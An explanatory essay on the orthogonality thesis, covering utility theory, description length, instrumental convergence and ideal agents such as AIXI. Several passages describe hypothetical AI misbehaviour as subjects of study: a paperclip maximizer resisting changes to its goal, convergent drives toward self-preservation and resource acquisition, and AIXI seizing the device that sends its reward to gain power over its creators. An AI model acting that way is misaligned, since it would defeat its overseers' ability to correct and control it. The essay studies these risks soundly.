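# The orthogonality thesis and the structure of the space of possible AI goals

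## Intelligence, goals and possible minds: the ideas the debate uses

The orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that a highly intelligent AI system could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012, and it is now a premise in many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Its standard illustration, the paperclip maximizer, comes from his earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would have no ill will toward people, but they depend on resources that it would use for something else.

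In Bostrom's version, a well-meaning team builds the paperclip maximizer by making a big mistake in designing its goals. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, credits the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and draws a different lesson. In Yudkowsky's version, the builders aim at some other goal but never have control of the outcome, and the system's internal processes settle on a goal that looks arbitrary to humans, such as filling the universe with tiny paperclip-shaped molecules.

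The example raises the questions of whether such an agent could exist and whether anyone is likely to build something like it. Answering yes to the first settles very little about the second. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper that named the thesis, where he separates what is logically possible from what would be practically easy. The second question is still debated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That argument starts from minds that evolved, so it bears more directly on which minds tend to arise than on which ones could exist.

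### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something close to instrumental rationality: "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A system is intelligent in this sense if it is good at working out what will happen and which actions would bring about a given result, whether or not that result is worth having. A reader who feels that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless is probably using the word in another legitimate sense, richer and closer to wisdom.

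Philosophers often use "rational" in a richer sense, and Bostrom borrows a case from Derek Parfit to show the difference. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and claims only that the man need not be stupid. The man could plan flawlessly to have all his dental surgery on Tuesdays, and by Bostrom's definition he would be highly intelligent.

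Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, use a different definition, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to Bostrom's sense but also requires breadth, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else scores low. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collects many definitions, including one that ties intelligence to making the best use of limited resources, such as time, but it rejects that requirement as "either superfluous, or wrong". The disagreement matters later because some objections to the orthogonality thesis apply only to reasoners with limited resources for thinking.

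A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The paperclip maximizer's one final goal is to make paperclips, but it can have many instrumental goals, such as getting steel, electricity and perhaps a steel supplier's goodwill. If it discovers a better way to make clips out of plastic, it will stop buying steel, but its final goal will stay the same. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to revise their instrumental goals routinely as they learn, so a change in the goals an agent visibly pursues is weak evidence that its final goal has changed.

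The distinction is much clearer for an imaginary machine than for a person. As Bostrom conceded in 2003, humans have competing drives and ideals, among which it is often hard to identify a top goal, and there may not be one. People also come to value new things for their own sake. For example, someone who never much liked children may decide to have one, correctly predicting that they will love the child. An AI system may not have clearly defined final goals either.

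### Utility functions

An agent that acts under uncertainty needs more than a goal. It has to trade a small chance of a great deal against the certainty of a little, and the usual way to represent such trades is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is then the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes that action:

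$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 2, 4 and 8, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would yield 4 and leaving it would yield an expected 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

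For a paperclip maximizer, the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The formula doesn't restrict what utilities are assigned to, so maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, as Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* This is a fact about the formalism, and it doesn't show that anybody could build a machine to match each ranking.

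The phrase "has a utility function" causes a good deal of trouble because, when applied to an AI system, it might describe a component inside the system or only a pattern in its choices. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, then some utility function exists such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences never run in a circle, that they have no sudden jumps, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which of the two it prefers. An agent can meet all four without doing any arithmetic. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes a long-standing split between those who take utility to be a real quantity,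 such as strength of desire, and those who take it to be a convenient summary of preferences.

Expected utility is "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", according to that entry, but it has serious critics, some of whom deny that an agent must be able to compare every pair of goods. It is also not obvious that advanced AI systems will fit the theory. Tarsney adopts it as a working assumption but doubts the common argument that competition or training must push every sufficiently optimized agent towards it.

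### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom paired the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would help with a very wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A paperclip maximizer may not value survival for its own sake, but it will usually make more clips if it survives. The two theses are logically independent, since final goals could vary freely without sharing any useful means, and a narrow range of final goals could still share many. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the convergence thesis into a claim about what would help agents and a claim about what they will do, and argues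 that the second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help nearly everyone, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but adds that one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants.

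### Description length

Judging whether a paperclip maximizer is likely requires a way of weighting possible agents, not just a list of them. A popular proposal gives more weight to simpler ones, and it depends on an exact definition of "simple".

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) introduces the idea with two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One is random. The other is a thousand 9s in a row. Written out, they take up the same space, but the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" pins down the second number completely in about twenty-five characters, and nothing much shorter than the digits themselves will pin down the first. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it:

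$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is the computer, or equivalently the programming language, that runs the program $p$, and the length of $p$ is counted in bits. That length depends on the choice of language, because for any string, however messy, someone could design a language in which a single bit stands for it. The usual defence is that a short program can translate between any two reasonable languages, so description lengths in one exceed those in the other by at most the length of the translator, but nobody has a rigorous account of "reasonable".

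Before any evidence comes in, a hypothesis with a description length of $K$ bits gets weight $2^{-K}$. This weighting is called a prior. Each added bit halves the weight, so ten added bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.

The halving can come from treating all programs alike, so it need not be an arbitrary penalty on complexity. Suppose all 1,024 strings of 10 bits are equally likely, and one program uses only the first 3 bits. The other 7 can be anything, so 128 of the strings are versions of that program, and together they have a chance of 1 in 8, or $2^{-3}$. A program that needs 4 bits has only 64 versions and a chance of 1 in 16. The shorter program is more likely because more strings begin with it. The *Treatise* makes the same point with coin flips, which supply a computer with random bits. Each program then turns up with exactly the probability that the rule assigns to it.

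Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this prior in the 1960s. The method is to consider every program that could be generating the data, give more weight to shorter ones, and discard any that the data contradict. The theory is an ideal, since no computer can carry out the full calculation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, one can construct a sequence that always continues with a bit to which the method gave at most an even chance. Preferring short programs is therefore a substantive assumption about the world, though often a good one.

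Goals can have description lengths too. A utility function takes in a description of an outcome and returns a number, and for any computable utility function there is a shortest program that computes it in a given language. A goal is simple, relative to that language, if this program is short.

### How a neural network is trained

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their builders do not write goals into them by hand. A neural network is a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which a modern language model has billions. Given some text, the formula yields a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training starts from random parameters. A second formula, the loss, measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the builders want, for instance how little probability it gave to the word that really came next. Gradient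 descent then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and moves all the parameters a small step downhill:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The procedure repeats this a great many times. Language models then usually go through further training in which a score for whole answers or finished tasks, called a reward, plays the guiding role.

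The loss or reward used to train a system need not be what the finished system pursues. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also picked up a tendency to collect keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered those and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little from such cases about far more capable systems. They at least show that good scores in training don't always predict what a system will do elsewhere.

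The parameters are also distinct from the function they compute, which is the network's overall mapping of inputs to outputs. A toy network that multiplies its input by two parameters, $a$ and $b$, computes the function $6x$ whether they are set to 2 and 3 or to 1 and 6. For the same reason, a network's size is a poor guide to how simple its function is. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that a model can be described by listing its parameters, which makes the length of the description proportional to their number. But a network with a billion parameters that outputs zero for every input computes a function that a line of code could express.

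Picking parameters at random therefore differs from picking functions at random. Let $a$ and $b$ in the toy network each be a whole number from 1 to 10, with all 100 pairs equally likely. Four of the pairs give the function $12x$, and only one gives $49x$.

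## What the orthogonality thesis claims, from its weakest version to its strongest

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis in 2012 without any weighting of this kind. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and added that more or less any final goal could in principle go with more or less any level of intelligence. Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so moving along one leaves your position on the other unchanged. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible artificial agent. The graph doesn't show how many agents of each kind anyone will build.

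The idea predates its name. In the 2003 paper on the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom called such a machine "perfectly possible" while warning against expecting artificial minds to have humanlike motives. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, illustrated the same mistake with old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and did not consider whether a giant insect would notice it. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky drew all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds and advised against claims about what all minds or no minds do. Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with the similar point that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem vastly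 different to us but are close neighbours among all possible minds.

Bostrom attached several qualifications to the graph. Complex goals take up memory, so a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold them. It would also be odd to say that an agent has a goal that isn't connected to how it makes decisions, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In the footnote about practical ease, he adds that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it hard to give it a chosen goal, including one that respects human beings.

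*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, argues that these concessions defeat the thesis because they exclude indefinitely many combinations of goal and intelligence. "Freely vary" is too strong if read literally, but the excluded combinations are mostly unintelligent agents with complex goals and agents whose goals undermine themselves, neither of which has much to do with worries about highly capable machines. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends only the part of the thesis that matters for those worries, arguing that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong sets aside whether goals and intelligence can vary freely over time.

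### Four claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims. The table orders them by how much we would learn about real AI systems if each were true, from least to most. A later claim doesn't always entail an earlier one.

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | For almost any goal and level of intelligence, some possible agent combines them | A wide range of coherent, manageable goals that no intelligent agent could have |
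| No extra cost | An intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to specify or build than the goal's own tractability requires | Goals that an intelligent agent could keep only with the help of blind spots or contortions |
| Independence | Among the agents that people actually produce, knowing how intelligent one is tells you little about its goals | A strong correlation between intelligence and some kind of goal |
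| Persistence | An agent that becomes more intelligent keeps the final goal it began with | Agents whose final goals shift as they become more capable |

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* states the existence claim most plainly: "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". The claim requires only one possible agent for each goal, so a particular design may be unsuited to some goals. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily adapt it to care about making huge diamonds out in the world, but other designs could have that goal. Yudkowsky also exempts impossible goals. No agent can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, whether it wants to or is paid to.

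Payment can also be used to test Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which says that making an agent want a goal for its own sake adds no extra difficulty. Suppose that aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. Yudkowsky claims that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as a superintelligence that worked for the aliens' money. That would be false if the agent could stay devoted to paperclips only by failing to notice something, such as how pointless they are, because this gap in its thinking would make it less capable than the paid superintelligence.

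Yudkowsky deliberately states the claim so that it could be false. He allows one goal to be harder to pursue than another only because the actions that achieve it are harder to find. If agents with unkind goals had special trouble keeping those goals, or designing successors that shared them, he would count this as evidence against orthogonality.

Jessica Taylor, who argues against the strong form, reads it as a statement about description length:

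$$K(A_{I,G}) \approx K(I) + K(G) + c$$

Here $A_{I,G}$ is an agent with intelligence $I$ and goal $G$, and $c$ is a constant, which might cover the code that joins the two parts. Suppose that, in some programming language, the intelligence takes a million bits, the goal of making paperclips takes a thousand, and a humane goal takes ten thousand. The two agents then take about 1,001,000 and 1,010,000 bits, plus the constant. The gap of 9,000 bits would be the same if the intelligence took a billion bits.

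The no-extra-difficulty claim still allows some goals to be harder to give an AI than others. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with the goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach than one with humanlike values. This fits the formula, since the simpler goal has the shorter description. A large extra term for particular pairings of intelligence and goal would not fit, for instance if giving a highly intelligent AI the goal of making paperclips took another ten million bits.

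The formula is easier to defend as an upper bound on an agent's length than as a lower bound. If someone can write a planning program that accepts any goal as a separate input, then the planner and the goal together completely describe an agent, so the agent needn't be much longer than its parts. It could be shorter, because a goal might reuse concepts that the intelligence already contains. Some pairings would then save more length than others, which is one of Taylor's objections. The formula also omits running time. Yudkowsky's version is partly about how much computation an agent needs, and a very short program can take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

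Independence is the claim that, across a population of agents, the chance that an agent has a certain goal hardly changes when you learn how intelligent the agent is, or roughly $P(G \mid I) \approx P(G)$. Whether this is true depends on who builds AI systems and how. Even if a paperclip maximizer were no harder to build than a kind AI of equal ability, a system's intelligence would be good evidence of its kindness if every well-funded developer built kind AIs and only hobbyists built anything else.

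One argument for the independence of intelligence and goals is based on how people make AI systems. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a LessWrong discussion of a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, includes a "process orthogonality thesis". It holds that one part of development builds in intelligence and another builds in goals, and that either part could vary greatly without much affecting how well the other works. One participant accepts this only as a rough idealization, because the series of tasks an agent needs to become generally intelligent may not separate neatly from whatever gives it its goals.

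Persistence concerns a single agent over time, and Bostrom argued for a conditional version of it in 2003. He reasoned that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend, and that a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness would likewise not deliberately get rid of it, because that would be a bad result by its present goal. In his 2012 paper, he presents goal preservation as an instrumental goal, separately from the orthogonality thesis, and allows exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that potential partners can trust it, or because other agents care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about what sort of agent to be, such as a compassionate one. Or it might discard part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to justify.

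These exceptions don't contradict the existence claim, since a highly intelligent agent can have a goal even if that goal later changes. A change of goals could also still be bad for humans. According to Yudkowsky, who is cautious about the wording, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability, though not the largest share, to the idea that only some goals can survive reflection in powerful AI systems, and that the human-friendly ones may not be among them.

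### Two meanings of "strong orthogonality"

Taylor calls the existence claim "weak orthogonality" and the no-extra-cost claim "strong orthogonality". Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use the same two labels for a distinction about environments. Let $C(G, I, E)$ mean that goal $G$ and intelligence $I$ are compatible in environment $E$. Setting aside the "more or less" in Bostrom's wording, their two versions are:

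$$\text{weak: } \forall G\,\forall I\,\exists E\; C(G,I,E) \qquad \text{strong: } \forall E\,\forall G\,\forall I\; C(G,I,E)$$

The weak version requires each pair of goal and intelligence to be compatible in at least one environment, while the strong version requires this in every environment. Miller and his co-authors attack only the strong version, using cases in which an AI rewrites its own utility function so that others will treat it better. They accept that the thesis holds fully for an AI far more powerful than anything around it, because such an AI needn't care how others treat it. An AI that faced a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. They expect an AI among many equals, where a slight disadvantage could be fatal, to abandon almost all of its original utility function.

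In the table's terms, these are mainly cases against persistence. Taylor could therefore write "strong orthogonality is false" and be denying something quite different from what Miller and colleagues would deny with the same words. If rivals pressed an AI into changing its goals, for example, that would not be evidence that a paperclip maximizer needs a longer program than the formula allows.

### Sliding between versions

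A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum has accused advocates of work on AI risk of switching between three versions of the thesis: that unfriendly AI is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely unrelated, so a friendly AI would be an extraordinary fluke. According to the critic, people argue for the first and then talk as though they had established one of the others. The critic calls this a motte and bailey, which means asserting a strong claim but retreating to a more defensible one when challenged.

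It is hard to say how many people do this. When the critic polled people on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. But some may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical connection", and in a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility.

Bostrom's language invites the stronger reading. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* compares the 2012 paper with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book no longer calls the constraints on the graph "weak", and it presents the thesis as a point about "the independence of intelligence and motivation". The 2012 paper already had a similar phrase. In statistics, two things are independent if learning about one gives you no information about the other, and Bostrom's arguments about possible agents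 don't support that claim about intelligence and motivation. But the formal statement of the thesis includes "in principle" in both works. The stronger reading probably starts with the word "orthogonal", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated".

In *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Nate Showell proposes starting from a specific goal and asking whether anyone could realistically create a general intelligence that has it, rather than assuming that a general AI exists and reasoning about what it might want. Developers can investigate Showell's question by trying to build such a system. Showell thinks the evidence so far points to "no". Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines model nothing beyond the board. Training on language has produced broader abilities, but Showell describes language models as poor at understanding images and at acting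 in physical environments.

The examples from language models are out of date, since these models can now interpret images and control robots. A more basic problem is that the evidence concerns narrow training, and a system with a narrow training objective need not have a narrow final goal. An AI could also acquire broad abilities from broad training and still end up caring about one odd thing. But Showell's question is good, and it is close to the one Bostrom raised in a footnote.

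### Is intelligence a single line?

Bostrom's graph needs an axis for intelligence, but intelligence may not fit on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do very well with some and very badly with others. To give each system a single score, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Equally plausible ways of doing this might give the same system very different scores. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, for example, but this doesn't show that they can handle the range of situations that people can.

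Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some systems are more general than others, meaning they succeed with a wider range of goals and environments. But they reject the idea that one non-arbitrary scale ranks everything. They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make.

If they are right, the existence claim needs new wording but keeps most of its content. It would replace "level of intelligence" with "profile of abilities", meaning how well a system does at each kind of task, and say that almost any profile could go with almost any final goal. Some systems can still be ranked. If one does at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, it is more capable however anyone weights the tasks. The no-extra-cost claim can be reworded in the same way, with the description length of a profile in place of $K(I)$. The graph's other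 axis, for goals, isn't really a line either, because goals such as counting sand and making paperclips have no obvious order.

The lack of a single scale of intelligence is a bigger problem for the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, because it seems quite possible that particular abilities tend to accompany particular goals. Training that makes a system good at predicting human feelings might also affect what it cares about, even if its skill at proving theorems were unrelated to its goals. A study that found no correlation between goals and an overall intelligence score could easily miss such a link.

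Arguments about AI risk need not assume that intelligence falls on a single scale. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the worry about AI systems seizing power requires only that systems be highly capable at various tasks useful for gaining power, which they suggest calling "supercapability". It doesn't rely on a unified general intelligence. Bostrom likewise allowed that a superintelligence might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

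Supercapability also helps answer Müller and Cannon, who argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the standard case for AI risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the premise that humans could lose control of AI requires general intelligence, while the premise that any goal is possible holds only for instrumental intelligence. But if humans could lose control of an AI simply because it is very skilled at a range of power-gaining tasks, the standard case can use the instrumental sense throughout.

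### What each claim can support

The existence claim counts against the view that a sufficiently smart machine will automatically be good. If a brilliant and indifferent agent is possible, then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee goodness. A participant in the LessWrong discussion remembers "otherwise smart and thoughtful" people who held this view, and according to another comment there, Yudkowsky held it at first because he thought that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them. The existence claim counts equally against the pessimistic view that any AI, however people build it, will end up caring only about its own survival.

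Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue that people could build a nice AI, and that they could also fail, in which case the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". The existence claim supports only the weaker conclusion that the AI need not decide to be nice. Predicting that a particular badly designed AI will keep its bad goal as it improves requires the persistence claim, at least for AI systems of that kind. Persistence can also be reassuring, and in 2003 Bostrom used it to argue that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. For that reason, he recommended building one with a clearly identifiable top goal.

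If the no-extra-difficulty claim is true, neither a terrible goal nor a kind one need make an agent less capable. An agent with a terrible goal may be easier to specify than a kind one if its goal is simpler.

If the independence claim is true, greater intelligence is no reason to expect an AI to have better or worse goals. The claim would hold in a world where every AI was kind, whatever its intelligence. Even this claim, therefore, can't support a forecast that AI systems will have bad goals without a further premise about which goals are common among the systems people build.

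In the LessWrong discussion, one participant tries to supply this premise by arguing that the vast majority of possible minds would lead to disaster, and that this counts for a lot while nobody knows what AI will be like or how people will build it. Another replies that building something narrows the possibilities to a small section, and that earlier technology gives us some reason to expect AI to do what its makers want.

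Bales and colleagues discuss a related point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He holds that safety will depend on the specific goals future systems develop, and that human intentions, technical limits and training methods will probably constrain those goals. Bales and colleagues would like both sides to pay more attention to the goals future systems are most likely to have. They add that if there are strong reasons to think the constraints are an illusion and future goals could be essentially arbitrary, nobody has yet stated those reasons clearly enough.

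## Arguments that any goal can be joined to high intelligence

The existence claim has better support than the other three, mostly from one short argument. As Bostrom puts it, an intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal".

The argument has three premises. First, an agent can work out what a plan would lead to without first deciding whether it would like the result. Second, any rule that scores outcomes can then rank the plans, as long as the agent can apply the rule in a reasonable time. Third, the search for a high-scoring plan uses only the scores, whatever they measure. If all three premises are true, replacing only an intelligent agent's scoring rule would produce an agent that plans just as well for a different goal.

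Suppose a planner runs a factory that can make paperclips and medicine. It considers three plans for the week and predicts what each would yield.

| Plan | Paperclips | Doses of medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the steel line | 900 | 0 |
| Run only the chemical line | 0 | 700 |
| Repair the generator, then run both lines | 600 | 400 |

If the planner's rule is to count paperclips, running the steel line scores 900, running the chemical line scores 0 and repairing the generator scores 600, so it runs the steel line. If the rule is to count doses, the same plans score 0, 700 and 400, so it runs the chemical line. If the rule gives one point for each paperclip and each dose, they score 900, 700 and 1,000, so it repairs the generator. Under all three rules, the planner makes the same predictions, calculates three scores and chooses the plan with the highest.

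A good check on an argument like this is whether it also supports something absurd. Yudkowsky considers the claim that some highly intelligent minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The variety of possible minds supports that claim about as well as it supports paperclip maximizers, but the plan-search argument doesn't support it at all. A planner with a different scoring rule still gets the yields right, but one that added wrongly would get them wrong and choose worse plans under any scoring rule.

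The factory example gives the planner three plans, but a real planner has to find its own among a huge number of possibilities and decide which facts are worth learning. A planner that counts only paperclips has no need to predict the doses, and after years of work it would probably know a lot about steel and little about chemistry. Yudkowsky accepts that choosing what to think about requires some ordering of what matters, but answers by appealing to instrumental convergence. He argues that a paperclip maximizer needs no natural curiosity to study electromagnetism, because it can see that physics will help it make more paperclips. Anyone who claims that it would neglect physics and make fewer paperclips as a result is claiming to know a better way to make them than it does.

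This answer works well for knowledge that is useful for almost everything. It doesn't show that agents with different goals would develop the same expertise or the same shortcuts for finding plans, but the existence claim requires only that they could all be highly intelligent. According to the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the main philosophical objection is instead that some true beliefs might motivate anyone who holds them. David Hume denied this.

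### Ideal agents

Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the existence claim in stages, beginning with agents with unlimited computing power. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000.

AIXI acts in a world that it doesn't know. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) allows this world to be anything computable. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and gives shorter ones more weight, as in Solomonoff's theory. It then follows the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action after any history, that has the highest weighted total of expected reward:

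$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the environment, $K(\nu)$ is its description length, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if $\nu$ were true, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons, once, and only two hypotheses remain. Under a 10-bit hypothesis, the left button gives a reward of 1. Under a 12-bit hypothesis, the right button gives a reward of 3. In each case the other button gives nothing. The shorter hypothesis has four times the weight, so the left button scores 4 × 1 = 4, the right button scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI presses left. If the possible reward on the right were 5, it would press right. If it had more presses to come, it would also consider what it could learn from each press. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI needs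 no separate instruction to explore, because reducing its uncertainty raises the reward it can expect later.

AIXI's formula doesn't depend on what the rewards are for. Armstrong argues that one could pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards AIXI whenever it achieves the goal, and that no other agent would do better. At this level of idealization, therefore, "the Orthogonality thesis seems true". An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, which used utility functions instead of reward signals, called the thesis "trivially true" for such idealized agents.

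No agent can expect to earn more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted as in AIXI's formula, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much depends on those weights, and therefore on the programming language used to measure description length. Some languages make AIXI behave terribly, and it never fully loses the bias it starts with. If one language defines AIXI and another defines the test of intelligence, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. These results undermine the description of AIXI as the best possible agent, but they weaken the argument about goals less, because that argument needs only a formula that works well in some sensible language, whatever the rewards are for.

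A more serious objection is that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, maximizes only its reward, which is a number in its own input. If people reward AIXI for making paperclips, its final goal is still the reward. It could get the maximum reward without making any paperclips if it took control of the device that sends the signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that AIXI represents only agents that maximize an external reward, and add that this could arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

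Wyeth and Hutter replace the total reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists whenever this function is continuous, which roughly means that what happens far enough in the future makes very little difference to the score. Some goals that fail this condition have no best policy. Suppose an agent gets a single prize, worth $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so no policy is best. An agent could still do very well by pressing at step 1,000, which earns 0.999, so the lack of a perfect agent for this goal doesn't rule out a highly intelligent one.

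Even in this broader version of AIXI, the utility function doesn't measure paperclips directly, because it is defined over the agent's history of actions and observations. Suppose one world contains real paperclips and another contains a perfect illusion of them. If the agent takes the same actions and receives the same observations in both, any such function must give them the same score. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world, so that the score depends on what the agent infers is in the world.

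Armstrong's other ideal agent, based on a thought experiment by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids the problem differently. A supercomputer outside the universe, with a decent understanding of physics, computes how events will unfold and advises an obedient agent inside it. Because the supercomputer computes the events, it can count the paperclips directly. Someone would still have to specify which arrangements of matter are paperclips, but Armstrong sets this difficulty aside.

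The objection to AIXI therefore does not refute the existence claim, but AIXI supports less than Armstrong's argument suggests. It shows that an extremely intelligent agent could maximize any reward signal, but an agent whose final goal concerns the outside world needs a different design.

### Physically possible agents

Nobody could build AIXI, which is uncomputable, or Laplace's supercomputer. Armstrong uses a thought experiment to extend the argument to agents that could physically exist. In it, an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, tries to design an AI that could run in our universe and would achieve G as well as possible. If it succeeds, an agent with goal G is physically possible.

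The designer can succeed only if an efficient agent with goal G is possible. Unlimited intelligence would be enough to find the best physically possible agent for G, but it couldn't produce one that physics rules out. The thought experiment therefore doesn't prove much by itself, but it leads to Armstrong's next step, working out what someone who denies the thesis has to believe.

Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must say that, for some goal G, no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist in the real world. It follows that a human society with vast resources, a million years and every incentive would fail to design one. To remove any moral reluctance, Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being who offers great rewards for a design, threatens to destroy people if they fail, and guarantees that nobody will ever run it. It also follows that neither training nor evolution could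 produce such an agent, and that the society could not achieve G itself, however badly it wanted to. Armstrong thinks this last consequence goes against everything we know about human nature.

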